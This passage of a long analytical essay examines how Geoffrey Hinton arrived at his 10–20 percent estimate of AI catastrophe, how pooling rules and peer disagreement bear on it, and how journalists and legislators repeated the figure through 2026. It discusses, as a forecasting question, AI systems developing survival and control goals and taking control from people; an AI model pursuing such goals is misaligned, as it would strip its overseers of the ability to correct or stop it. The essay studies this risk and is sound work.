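
Anchoring may also have influenced him. In the classic experiment, described in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects, having rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen 65, even though the wheel clearly had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

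Interviewers have suggested several figures to Hinton, and a suggested figure can strongly influence an estimate when nobody knows the answer. Thompson said he believed Hinton had put the risk of something catastrophic in the next 20 years at about 20 percent, and asked whether that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied. Digital Watch's summary reports the 20 percent as Hinton's estimate, though it was Thompson who stated the figure. When CBS asked Hinton for a probability in March 2023 without suggesting one, he didn't give one.

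This is weak evidence that interviewers changed his mind, because Thompson was repeating what he took to be Hinton's own published view, and Hinton had only to recognise it. But it does affect how much weight his consistency deserves. Over the years, he might have rethought the question each time and reached the same range, or he might have let his old answer stand when an interviewer repeated it to him.

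Hinton's own earlier figure is the most likely anchor for the estimate he gave in the METR session. An April 2024 article in TechRadar put his estimate at 10 percent and reported that Elon Musk agreed with him that the risk was about "10% or 20%". Both numbers were therefore attributed to Hinton at least two months before he told METR how he had reached them. He may have made the same adjustment earlier and was now explaining it. But it is also possible that the 10 percent began as a rough guess, and that he used "the opinions of everybody I know" to justify it when his private view had risen well above it.

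### Two rules for combining probabilities

In statistics, pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Hinton described no such calculation and very probably made none, but working through one shows how much he must have trusted his colleagues over himself.

The simplest rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w × (own view) + (1 − w) × (colleagues' view)

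Suppose, for illustration, that Hinton's own estimate is 50 percent, his colleagues all say 5 percent, and he settles on 15 percent, the middle of his range. If w is the weight he gives his own estimate, then 0.15 = 0.50w + 0.05(1 − w), so w = 0.10 / 0.45, or about 22 percent. This is roughly the weight his estimate would have if he averaged it equally with those of three or four colleagues.

The other standard rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

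L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 at 50 percent, about −1.73 at 15 percent and about −2.94 at 5 percent. The rule is then

L(P) = w × L(own view) + (1 − w) × L(colleagues' view)

With the same inputs, −1.73 = 0 × w − 2.94(1 − w), so w is about 41 percent. Under this rule, Hinton would have given that much weight to his own view and the other 59 percent to everyone else's views combined.

The weights for the whole of his range, with the same assumed starting points of 50 and 5 percent, are as follows.

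| Final estimate | Weight on own view, averaging probabilities | Weight on own view, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 25% |
| 15% | 22% | 41% |
| 20% | 33% | 53% |

The 5 percent is invented, but averaging probabilities limits the weight Hinton could have given his own view, whatever his colleagues thought. If he had started at 50 percent and every colleague had said zero, he could have given his own view a weight of at most 40 percent to reach 20, or 20 percent to reach 10. Since he said "more than 50", the limits would be lower still. If he was averaging in this way, he trusted other people's judgement more than his own.

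The two rules differ because log-odds fall steeply as a probability approaches zero. Lowering an estimate from 5 percent to 0.01 percent hardly changes an average of probabilities, but it lowers the log-odds by more than six units, about twice the drop from 50 percent to 5 percent. If the typical colleague were as sceptical as LeCun, at 0.01 percent, and Hinton kept the weights that gave 15 percent above, averaging probabilities would give about 11 percent and averaging log-odds about 0.4 percent.

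The same thing happens with the two friends Hinton named to Bartlett, LeCun and Yudkowsky. If LeCun's estimate is 0.01 percent and Yudkowsky's is 99.999 percent, as Hinton claimed, the equally weighted average of the probabilities is 50 percent. Averaging the log-odds gives 76 percent, because 99.999 is closer to 100 than 0.01 is to 0. If Yudkowsky's figure were 95 percent instead, averaging the probabilities would give 47.5 percent, and averaging the log-odds would give about 4 percent. So "in between" could mean 76 percent or 4 percent, depending on exactly how sure Yudkowsky is, and Hinton seems to have been mistaken about that.

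Neither rule is correct in all circumstances. If everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it counts, averaging log-odds gives the same result whether they pool their estimates before or after taking it into account. Averaging probabilities lacks that property, but one overconfident person distorts the result much less. Under the log-odds rule, a single colleague who said exactly zero would force the result to zero, whatever the others thought. That is a serious drawback on a subject where some experts are nearly certain in each direction.

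### The case for deferring

Whether Hinton was right to lower his number falls under what philosophers call peer disagreement, which they have debated since the early 2000s. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed as you are about a question and as good at thinking about it. In David Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out in their heads what every diner owes on a restaurant bill. One is confident that it is $43 and the other that it is $45. Most people agree that each should now be much less sure, even if one of them did the sum correctly, because neither has any reason apart from the sum itself to think that the other slipped. Adam Elga defended a strong version of this idea, the equal weight view, which holds that you should think a peer as likely to be right as you are.

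Much of this fits Hinton, since LeCun and Bengio know neural networks about as well as he does and had seen the same systems. He also has particular reasons for humility. He told Bartlett that he had been slow to see the risk of AI becoming smarter than people, which others had recognised 20 years earlier. He conceded to Thompson that his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was off by a factor of about three. Given that record, when able colleagues think the danger is much smaller, he has good reason to suspect that he has overestimated it.

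Deferring to others is also reasonable for someone whose words carry unusual weight. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the influence of an essay in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's death as nearly certain. The essay contained little argument, and the post attributes its effect largely to readers' habit of giving his views weight. If Hinton had said "more than 50 percent" in every interview, many people would have adopted that number on his reputation alone. By giving a figure that allowed for his critics' views, he did some of the discounting that his audience might not have done.

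The size of the discount is harder to justify, and philosophers disagree about it. Thomas Kelly has argued that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. He thinks that if one person reasoned well and the other badly, the one who reasoned well may be entitled to adjust their view less, even though both have heard the same disagreement. On that view, how much Hinton should have discounted his own estimate depends on whether his arguments about subgoals and control are good, so a rule about averaging can't settle it.

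Elga himself allowed for disagreements that run through a whole cluster of related questions. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so neither need regard the other as a peer on the subject. Hinton and LeCun are in a similar position. Hinton thinks language models are getting better at reasoning and at modelling the world, and that they can develop dangerous aims nobody designed. LeCun disputes each of these claims. In Hinton's view, LeCun is wrong on nearly every question that leads up to the one about extinction, so Hinton has reason to give LeCun's number less weight than his prizes would suggest. But LeCun can say the same of Hinton, and a rule that lets each man ignore the other does little to encourage humility in either.

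Christensen's restaurant example shows one way to handle extreme opinions. If the friend had announced that each diner owed $450, more than the entire bill, nobody would suggest moving halfway toward her figure. Hinton seems to view certainty in either direction similarly. But if he discounted both LeCun and Yudkowsky as extreme, then more moderate colleagues must have been mostly responsible for lowering his estimate from 50 percent, and he has not said who they are.

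Outsiders deciding how far to defer to Hinton face a similar problem. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, another forum post, responds to a friend who had changed his mind sharply after hearing such an expert. It recommends giving the pioneers of deep learning more weight than most other sources, but giving any one expert less weight on existential risk than on most problems. That seems sensible, but it gives a listener little guidance when the estimates of two of the three 2018 Turing Award laureates differ by a factor of at least 5,000. Hinton has also given more than one number, so a listener who defers to him still has to choose between them.

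### Objections to the way he did it

The first problem with "everybody I know" is that Hinton's acquaintances are not a representative sample of any group. He knows many people who build neural networks, including former students and colleagues at companies that sell them. If he had spent his career among arms control specialists or AI safety researchers, the same method might have given a quite different answer. He noticed a similar problem in another setting, when he told Bartlett that three quarters of the stories in his phone's news feed were about AI and that he could not tell whether the whole world was talking about it or his feed was just showing him those stories.

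The opinions of Hinton's colleagues also depend on one another. LeCun trained with Hinton. In the autumn of 2023, while they were arguing in public about extinction, Andrew Ng posted a photograph from Hinton's Google retirement party and LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio, VentureBeat reported. A year earlier, Hinton and LeCun had both disputed critics' claim that deep learning had hit a wall. People who share teachers, conferences and employers tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of their opinions can be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

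Statistics gives a rough measure of how much less. If n people's errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), then averaging their views is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten colleagues whose opinions have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation among Hinton's friends, but if it is anywhere near that high, ten sceptics should not have changed his estimate much more than two independent ones would.

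Hinton told METR that he does not say what he actually thinks. The most serious objection to this is that his colleagues are also trying to judge the risk, and the considered view of someone with his knowledge is part of the evidence they need. Suppose ten researchers each privately think the risk is 50 percent and believe the other nine would say 5 percent. If each announces an equally weighted average of all ten views, they will all say 9.5 percent. Each will then see that everyone else is below 10 percent and conclude that they were right to be modest. The result looks like a consensus that the risk is below 10 percent, although all ten privately think it is 50 percent.

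There is no sign that anything so extreme has happened among AI researchers, and LeCun, for one, plainly isn't hiding any alarm. But the example shows why the habit is risky when many people adopt it. Stating both numbers and saying which is which would be a simple remedy. Hinton did this at METR. The problem arose partly in shorter interviews, where he gave only the range and nobody asked how he had reached it.

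### Counting the same doubts twice

Hinton's announced range can distort an average, as the bridge engineer's announced estimate did. In the same illustrative figures as before, Hinton's own view is 50 percent, his colleagues' is 5, and his announced estimate is 15. A journalist who wants to give Hinton and his colleagues equal weight, but knows only the announced figure, averages 15 and 5 and gets 10 percent. If she used his own view, she would get 27.5 percent.

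Hinton's 15 percent is already a weighted average, with 22 percent of the weight on his own view and 78 percent on his colleagues'. The journalist meant to give Hinton's view half the weight, but averaging in the 15 percent figure at half weight gives his own view only 11 percent. Averaging log-odds does not fix this, since the result is about 9 percent using the announced figure and about 19 percent using his own.

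Hinton's range is partly an average of what other people in the field think, which is easy to miss when it is listed among other experts' estimates. When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10 percent, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that influential figures had held similar positions for years. It cited Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, Musk at as much as 20 and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, at 25. A reader would naturally take these as three separate judgements that roughly agree.

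Musk's estimate is even less independent, because in early 2024 he presented it as agreement with Hinton. By that October he was giving 10 to 20 percent as his own view (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). He may have good reasons for it, but its match with Hinton's range adds very little evidence for either estimate. If Hinton also takes Musk's opinion into account, he is partly deferring to his own estimate.

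Researchers who want to combine people's opinions have to ask for each person's own view. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of conversations with people working in the field, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others. Their errors may still be related, because they share teachers and reading, but each person's doubts are counted only once.

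The 10 to 20 percent estimate is therefore the better one for a reader who relies on Hinton alone, because he thought it allowed for the chance that he was wrong. His figure of "more than 50" percent is a better starting point for averaging his view with those of LeCun, Bengio and others.

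## How the figure came to be cited as an expert estimate

Most people who know Hinton's number came across it in a news story, a reference list or a politician's speech, usually without the word "guess" and almost never with his remark about other people's opinions. By September 2026, Common Dreams was reporting in the present tense that Hinton "estimates" the risk at 10 to 20 percent, in a story about the politician Abdul El-Sayed's call for a pause in AI development.

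### From a broadcast to a background fact

The Today interview spread partly through reposts. *"Godfather of AI" Demands Strict Regulations*, dated 28 December 2024, is Julia Conley's story for Common Dreams as reposted by the Consumers' Association of Penang, a Malaysian campaign group. The story reported that Hinton put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent and that he had won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics. It omitted that he had answered "Not really" when asked whether his view had changed, but it named the radio programme, so readers could look for the recording.

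Later versions are harder to trace. On 28 May 2025, *Geoffrey Hinton*, a listing by New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, included his warning of "a 10-20% chance of completely…", with the text cut off before it named the event. In September 2026, when Hinton was due to brief US senators, Common Dreams wrote that he "has estimated" a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within three decades. The range and period match the site's December 2024 story, but the sentence no longer mentions the BBC or a date.

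Some reference pages simplify the estimate further. Longterm Wiki's *Geoffrey Hinton* has a summary, written by a language model, that gives his estimate as "10% extinction risk in 5-20 years". Other lists give both of his figures and label which is his own impression and which allows for other people's views.

A Financial Times interview with Hinton, reposted by Today in the Markets, explains some of the confusion about the time period. He said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, which he thought "would be a reasonable number". This may well be the estimate that later interviewers reminded him of, and it matches the 20 years on PauseAI's list. It also gives the event and the period in his own words, which the quoted part of the Today interview does not. But he was recommending a number for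 governments to use, which is not quite the same as reporting what he believed.

### In Parliament and Congress

Lawmakers have quoted both of Hinton's figures. Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025) shows Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opening a House of Commons debate on 10 December 2025. According to Westminster Brief's copy of the official record, he introduced Hinton as "a winner of the Nobel prize in physics" and quoted him as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. He left out the 10 to 20 percent that Hinton had given in the same answer. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI and the author of *Driven to Extinction* for helping him prepare. Campaigners may have supplied the quotation, though the record doesn't show whether they did.

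An estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, changed in the same way when it was cited in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, who had help with his speech from the campaign group ControlAI, said the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25 percent (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Axios quotes Amodei's 25 percent as the chance of things going "really, really badly", which includes outcomes well short of destruction. In the same debate, Baroness Foster cited Hinton without a number, repeating his argument that people have never encountered anything cleverer than themselves. Her listeners could judge that argument for themselves, but could not have judged a percentage given without reasons.

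Three weeks later Lord Strasburger told the House of Lords that "reviews of expert reviews" suggested a 5 to 20 percent probability of existential catastrophe, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He didn't name the reviews, so listeners couldn't tell whether they included Hinton's guess. He also said that a majority of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but the actual share was 48 percent. He closed by citing a remark by Hinton, "the godfather of AI", that it was a good time to be 76.

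The House of Lords Library had prepared a more cautious briefing for peers to use in the 8 January debate, and it gives nobody's personal percentage. The Library's researchers wrote that the likelihood of losing control of AI is uncertain and that experts disagree about when, "if ever", it will become a significant risk. That is accurate but hard to use in a speech of three or four minutes.

The fullest public discussion of Hinton's number by a legislator took place at the US Capitol, where Senator Bernie Sanders had invited four researchers, two of them Chinese. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) dates the event to 29 April 2026. In a transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders cites Hinton, "the Nobel Prize winner and the godfather of AI", as giving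 a 10 to 20 percent chance for AI "to wipe us out". He then asked whether "people like" Hinton were exaggerating "when they say" this, which made one man's guess sound like the view of a group.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replied that they were "sugarcoating it" and that the risk was probably well above 20 percent. But he meant the risk of the end of "civilization as we know it" if companies carried on with completely unregulated AI. David Krueger of the University of Montreal then explained the number more accurately than most people do, saying that Hinton personally believes the risk is more like 50 percent and lowers it only because of other experts' views. Sanders called this "very comforting" and turned to the next speaker.

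Within two days, Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), a summary written by AI, described the panel as a "hearing" and Tegmark as a witness. Another Citizen Portal summary described committee members citing "public estimates by researchers including Jeffrey Hinton". A person searching for congressional testimony on AI risk could now find Hinton's guess presented as the estimates of several researchers, with his first name misspelled.

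### How the number changes in the retelling

Between February and April 2026, Sanders's descriptions of Hinton's warning shifted from loss of control to extinction. The Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records him telling the Senate on 25 February that many experts, including Hinton, had warned him of "a real chance" of people losing control to AI. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a Wall Street Journal article of 2 April, he wrote that Hinton warned of a real chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". He added the number in late April, in a statement on X reprinted in Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026). The quotation there, including its bracketed edit, reads "10% to 20% chance [for AI] to wipe us out".

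Hinton has talked about both dangers, so each of these warnings may fairly report something he said. But the one Sanders says he heard from Hinton personally was the mildest of the three, and a reader who saw them all would probably think they were the same warning.

The range became a single figure in July 2025, when Nicholas Thompson suggested "about 20% in the next 20 years" and Hinton more or less agreed. This combined the top of Hinton's later range with the period he had once given for 10 percent. If the risk is the same every year, 20 percent over 20 years means an annual risk of about 1.1 percent, roughly double the 0.5 percent implied by 15 percent over 30 years, the middle of the newspapers' version. Longterm Wiki's "5-20 years" allows an even wider spread, because 10 percent in five years means about four times the annual risk of 10 percent in 20.

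Hinton told Thompson straight away that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Digital Watch's full report of the session includes that remark, but the short summary at the top of the page leaves it out. The outcome being estimated also changed during the conversation. Thompson had asked about "something catastrophic happening to humanity". A moment later he jokingly asked whether Hinton's tiger cub, a metaphor for AI, had a 20 percent chance of devouring everyone or was certain to devour 20 percent of them. Hinton chose the first, which means extinction.

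JLW Newsletter's *What Are the Odds?* wrongly reports that Hinton lowered his estimate. Under the heading "Hinton Revises His Apocalypse Forecast", it says he gave roughly a 50 percent chance of AI taking over when he left Google in 2023, then came down to 10 to 20 percent by the BBC interview of December 2024. The writer calls this shift "telling" and infers that Hinton thinks the field is responding to the warnings. But in a single answer at METR in June 2024, Hinton gave "more than 50%" as his own view and 10 to 20 percent as a figure that allowed for other people's views. The even odds he gave Newsnight a month earlier were for an attempted takeover, not a successful one.

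The Guardian had reported the same BBC interview as an increase from 10 percent, while the newsletter compared the new range with 50 percent. Neither was the right earlier figure to use. The newsletter's mistake is more damaging because it comes with a reassuring explanation. In July 2025, Hinton told Thompson that things were probably getting worse and that very little was being done about the existential threat.

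These ten examples, in order of date, show what people kept and what they dropped.

| Date | Who repeated it | Number | Event | Time horizon | Qualifier | Credential given | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2024 | Consumers' Association of Penang, reposting Common Dreams | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | "Could" | "Godfather of AI"; Nobel in physics | BBC Radio 4 |
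| 28 May 2025 | RNZ | 10–20% | Missing; the text breaks off | None | None | "Godfather of AI" | Its own item on Hinton |
| 9 July 2025 | Digital Watch, short summary | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | None | Nobel; a "godfather of AI" | The session itself |
| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed MP, in Westminster Brief | More than 50% | "The existential threat" | None | "I actually think" | Nobel in physics; a godfather of AI | None |
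| 29 January 2026 (last update) | Longterm Wiki, machine summary | 10% | Extinction | 5 to 20 years | Mentions his "honest uncertainty" | AI pioneer | None |
| 25 February 2026 | Bernie Sanders, in the Congressional Record | None; "a real chance" | Losing control to AI | None | "Could" | "The godfather of AI" | What Hinton told him |
| 2 April 2026 | Sanders, in the Wall Street Journal | None; "a real chance" | AI wiping out humanity | None | "Could" | Nobel; "godfather of AI" | None |
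| 29 April 2026 | Bernie Sanders, in Pekingnology's transcript | 10–20% | AI wiping "us" out | None | None | Nobel; "the godfather of AI" | None |
| 9 September 2026 | Axios | 10–20% | Human extinction | None | None | Nobel; "godfather of AI" | None |
| September 2026 | Common Dreams, on the Senate briefing | 10–20% | Human extinction | Three decades | "Could" | Nobel; "godfather of AI" | None |

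Seven of the ten mention Hinton's Nobel Prize, but none mentions that he arrived at 10 to 20 percent by lowering his own estimate to allow for other people's opinions.

### Why repetition looks like confirmation

Social scientists use the term "woozle effect" when a claim gains credibility because people cite it, and then cite one another's citations, although nobody has added evidence. The name comes from an A. A. Milne story in which Winnie-the-Pooh and Piglet track an animal called a woozle around a clump of trees in the snow. They grow more alarmed as the footprints multiply, not realizing that the footprints are their own.

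Hinton's number has spread in much the same way. He offers a guess in an interview, and a reporter quotes it. A campaign group reposts the report, a later article says he "has estimated" the risk, and a summary of a political event refers to estimates by researchers. Even if each writer copied the number correctly, a reader who sees all of these accounts can easily conclude that many people have studied the risk and reached roughly the same answer.

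Counting repeated quotations of one expert as independent warnings can greatly inflate a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that the danger is serious, which is odds of 1 to 99. She also thinks an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is serious as if it isn't. One warning should double her odds to 2 to 99, or about 2 percent. Ten independent warnings would double them ten times, to 1,024 to 99, or about 91 percent. But ten articles quoting the same expert amount to one warning, because they would quote him whether he was right or wrong, so her estimate should still be about 2 percent.

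This is a mild case of the effect, because Hinton did say 10 to 20 percent, and more than once. In the worst cases, the original source does not support the claim at all. Hinton's repetition of the figure is good evidence that he stands by it in public, but it adds no evidence about AI.

### What a Nobel Prize adds

The Nobel Prize widened the audience for Hinton's estimate more than it strengthened the case for it. Hinton gave the 10 to 20 percent range at METR in June 2024, before the Royal Swedish Academy announced his prize in October, and repeated it on the radio in December. He won the prize for work he had done decades earlier.

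Few people who mention Hinton's Nobel Prize explain what it was for. A Canadian Senate committee did when it heard from him on 26 February 2026. His introduction in the Senate of Canada transcript credits him with discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible, including the Boltzmann machine. A listener could work out from that which of his claims the prize supports, whereas "Nobel Prize winner" alone suggests a general authority on the future.

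Hinton's argument for a high risk had four steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, it seeks control, it gets control, and the result is a catastrophe. His expertise bears most directly on the first step, but also on the second, because a system's goals depend on how it learns. Whether the system could take control depends on computer security, armies, and how quickly governments notice, while whether people would survive afterwards depends on its goals by then. His physics prize is little evidence of expertise on these last two steps, and political scientists or security officials might know more than he does about the third.

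Nobody is an established expert on this forecast, because no one has a record of predicting what happens when a species builds something more intelligent than itself. If listeners accepted only proven forecasters, they would have to ignore everybody, including the people who say the risk is negligible. So it is reasonable to ask someone who understands at least half of the problem.

A warning from someone who helped build a technology is also evidence in itself. Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords on 8 January that people like Hinton cannot be dismissed as Luddites, because they are "the architects of this brave new world". Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, and his warnings cast doubt on the value of his life's work, which people seldom do unless they believe what they are saying.

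This is a good argument that he is sincere, but a weaker one that he is right. Among a hundred leading builders of AI, a few would probably be very frightened even if the danger were tiny, and reporters would quote those few. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many builders are alarmed, and Yann LeCun, for one, is not. Sounding the alarm also doesn't always go against a builder's interests. Axios reported that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his own figure in September 2026, many people saw either a public relations blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market launch. Hinton is harder to suspect of such marketing because he left his company before he began campaigning.

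His standing is therefore a good reason to consider his argument about machines that seek control, but it does not help anyone choose between 10 percent and 50 percent. Hinton doesn't claim otherwise, and he told Thompson there was "no really good way to estimate any of them".

### The objection to trading numbers

Some of the people most frightened of AI dislike the habit of exchanging these figures. A footnote on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says that people in Silicon Valley trade P(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and that this dulls them to what the numbers mean. The writers argue that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately, but that people who swap such figures at parties start to treat them as part of a science fiction story.

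They also worry that high numbers could help bring about the disaster. If most researchers give a high figure because they expect governments to do nothing, a minister who hears only the figure may conclude that nothing can be done, and so do nothing. The politicians who cited Hinton have instead called for action. Mohamed asked for an AI bill, Strasburger for a moratorium on superintelligence, and Sanders for a halt to building new data centres. They may have wanted these measures already, but the numbers did not make them give up.

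The footnote appears beneath a long list of such numbers. The writers defend the list by saying that the figures may be nowhere near reality, but that readers should take them as experts throughout the field "reporting that we're facing a genuine emergency". That is a reasonable way to interpret alarm among so many people, but it is harder to reconcile with printing only the higher of Hinton's two figures, because readers can't tell that he had offered a lower one for public use.

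The list often prints the question along with the answer, and in that respect it is more careful than most news stories. When an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100, she said "like 20 percent or something", off the top of her head. Jan Leike of Anthropic was offered a range of 10 to 90 percent and said he would probably give the same one. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered in 2011 with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. With the questions attached, these read as off-the-cuff answers about different things, whereas a table of P(doom) values would make them look like measurements of the same quantity.

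People outside the field tend to hear such estimates as measurements. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. Strasburger similarly told the Lords that even a 1 percent risk would be unthinkable in aviation. The comparison is a fair guide to what to do if the number is right, since nobody should board that plane. But it misleads about how well anyone knows the number, because aviation risk can be estimated from past crashes and Hinton had no comparable record to use.

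Sanders's staff also cited Hinton in draft legislation, this time for a policy proposal that legislators can debate without first agreeing on a probability of extinction. One finding in a draft of the data centre bill, dated 24 March 2026, cites him and Yoshua Bengio for their call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

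## What Hinton has said in 2025 and 2026

Hinton kept giving interviews while politicians were quoting him. In 2025 he gave 10 to 20 percent first for an AI takeover and later for human extinction, and he called the number a wild guess and a gut feeling. In September 2026 he accepted 10 percent for extinction within ten years, a much shorter period than newspapers had given for his earlier figure. Six weeks later, El País quoted him in a headline as saying 1 percent.

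### "Just a wild guess"

In an interview CBS broadcast in April 2025, Hinton described the possibility that AI systems will "get much smarter than us and then just take control away from us". Fortune quotes him as saying that its probability was "very likely more than 1%" and very likely less than 99 percent, and that pretty much all the experts could agree on that. These opening bounds were almost as wide as those he had given CBS two years earlier, when he said the chance of AI wiping out humanity was between "naught percent and 100 percent".

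LeCun and Yudkowsky would not, by Hinton's account of their views. The figure for the lower bound, 1 percent, comes up twice more in reports of what he said later.

He then gave his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, saying he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". In TechSpot's version of the quotation, he immediately added that the estimate was "just a wild guess". A year earlier, Musk had said he agreed with Hinton when giving his own figure.

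In this interview, Hinton estimated the chance that AI becomes much smarter than people and then takes control, and he gave no time horizon. Unlike his other statements, this wording makes clear that the figure already allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance that somebody would, for example, his range would imply a 12.5 to 25 percent risk of takeover once the system existed.

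To explain how people should feel about this, he compared humanity to the owner of a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless she can be very sure that it won't want to kill her when it grows up. The comparison is a good argument for worrying, but it would apply equally well if the risk were 5 or 60 percent. It also describes a risk of being killed, which is slightly different from the loss of control that his number referred to.

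In the same interview, he said AI companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research, far more than they do. His estimate presumably assumes they won't, but he didn't say how much lower it would be if they did.

That summer, Hinton similarly told Steven Bartlett that the range rested on gut feeling. He also told Nicholas Thompson, who had suggested 20 percent over 20 years, that all such numbers were "just gut feelings".

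In August, at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, Hinton again applied his estimate to extinction. According to *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*, a short dig.watch news item, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, though the line under the headline gives only 20 percent. He argued that attempts to keep people "dominant" would fail once AI was more intelligent than people, because powerful systems would inevitably develop goals of survival and control.

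Between April and August, Hinton kept the same range but moved it from an AI takeover to human extinction, a much more severe event. The two statements are consistent only if a takeover is likely to lead to extinction. For example, if AI could cause extinction only by first taking control, a 20 percent chance of takeover and a 10 percent chance of extinction would mean that half of all takeovers kill everyone, and a 15 percent chance of each would mean that all of them do. Hinton may believe something like this, but he has also talked about ways people might live alongside AI systems more capable than themselves. It seems more likely that he was using one number for "AI goes terribly wrong" and describing the outcome differently on different occasions.

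### The Newsnight interview of September 2026

By September 2026 other people were giving the estimates, and Hinton was commenting on them. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning as the company prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. He also wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private.

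The next day, Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton on the BBC's Newsnight and asked whether he thought the odds of AI killing everyone in the next ten years were above 10 percent. Her question was unusual in specifying an event, a probability and a time horizon.

Reports disagree about whose claim she was putting to him, though Hinton was answering the same question either way. 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Business Insider story, credits it to Coxon. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026) credits it to Evan Hubinger, Coxon's colleague at Anthropic, as Axios did that week. Pastor (2026), in *Están jugando con nuestras vidas*, also names Hubinger as the source of the "more than 10%" that had spread on Twitter. But that article's headline puts the number next to the phrase about gambling with lives, which 凤凰网 attributes to Coxon, so readers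 could easily have confused the two men. When he resigned, Coxon may also have repeated Hubinger's figure.

Derbyshire asked Hinton about a risk of more than 10 percent. Hinton replied that the risk was extremely hard to estimate, because people had never before created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. He then said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The News International published these quotes, but its introduction reports that he told the BBC the probability is "over" 10 percent.

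Calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" is also weaker than saying "my estimate is 10 percent". Someone who says it could think the same of 5 or 30 percent, much as "not inconceivable" in 2023 fitted almost any probability. The reply therefore doesn't show that Hinton had dropped the upper half of his usual range. He did, however, accept a figure for the death of all humans within ten years, which is more specific than anything in his 2025 interviews.

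凤凰网 reports that Hinton also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1 percent, and repeated that nobody knows how to estimate it. It also reports him saying that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or even less, while others expected it much sooner. Both remarks are translated back from Chinese, so his original English may have been milder or stronger.

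It is not obvious how he could rule out 1 percent if nobody can make a sensible estimate. Presumably he thinks the arguments for danger are strong enough to exclude very low numbers but too weak to choose among higher ones. That position is reasonable and close to what he told CBS in 2025, but it depends on his reasons for thinking AI would seek control. He mostly told Derbyshire how AI could get rid of people. He said it could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", mentioned cyberattacks and a lethal virus, and said there were countless other ways "if it wanted to". His 10 percent estimate also has to include a guess about whether AI would want to get rid of people.

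The remark about time is similarly unclear. 凤凰网 presents the shrinking period as the time in which the catastrophe could happen. But in 2023 Hinton said he used to expect AI to take 30 to 50 years to become smarter than people. He may have been telling Derbyshire how that forecast had changed, in which case "ten years or less" is when he expects superintelligence, and extinction could follow later or not at all.

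### October 2026 and the 1 percent headline

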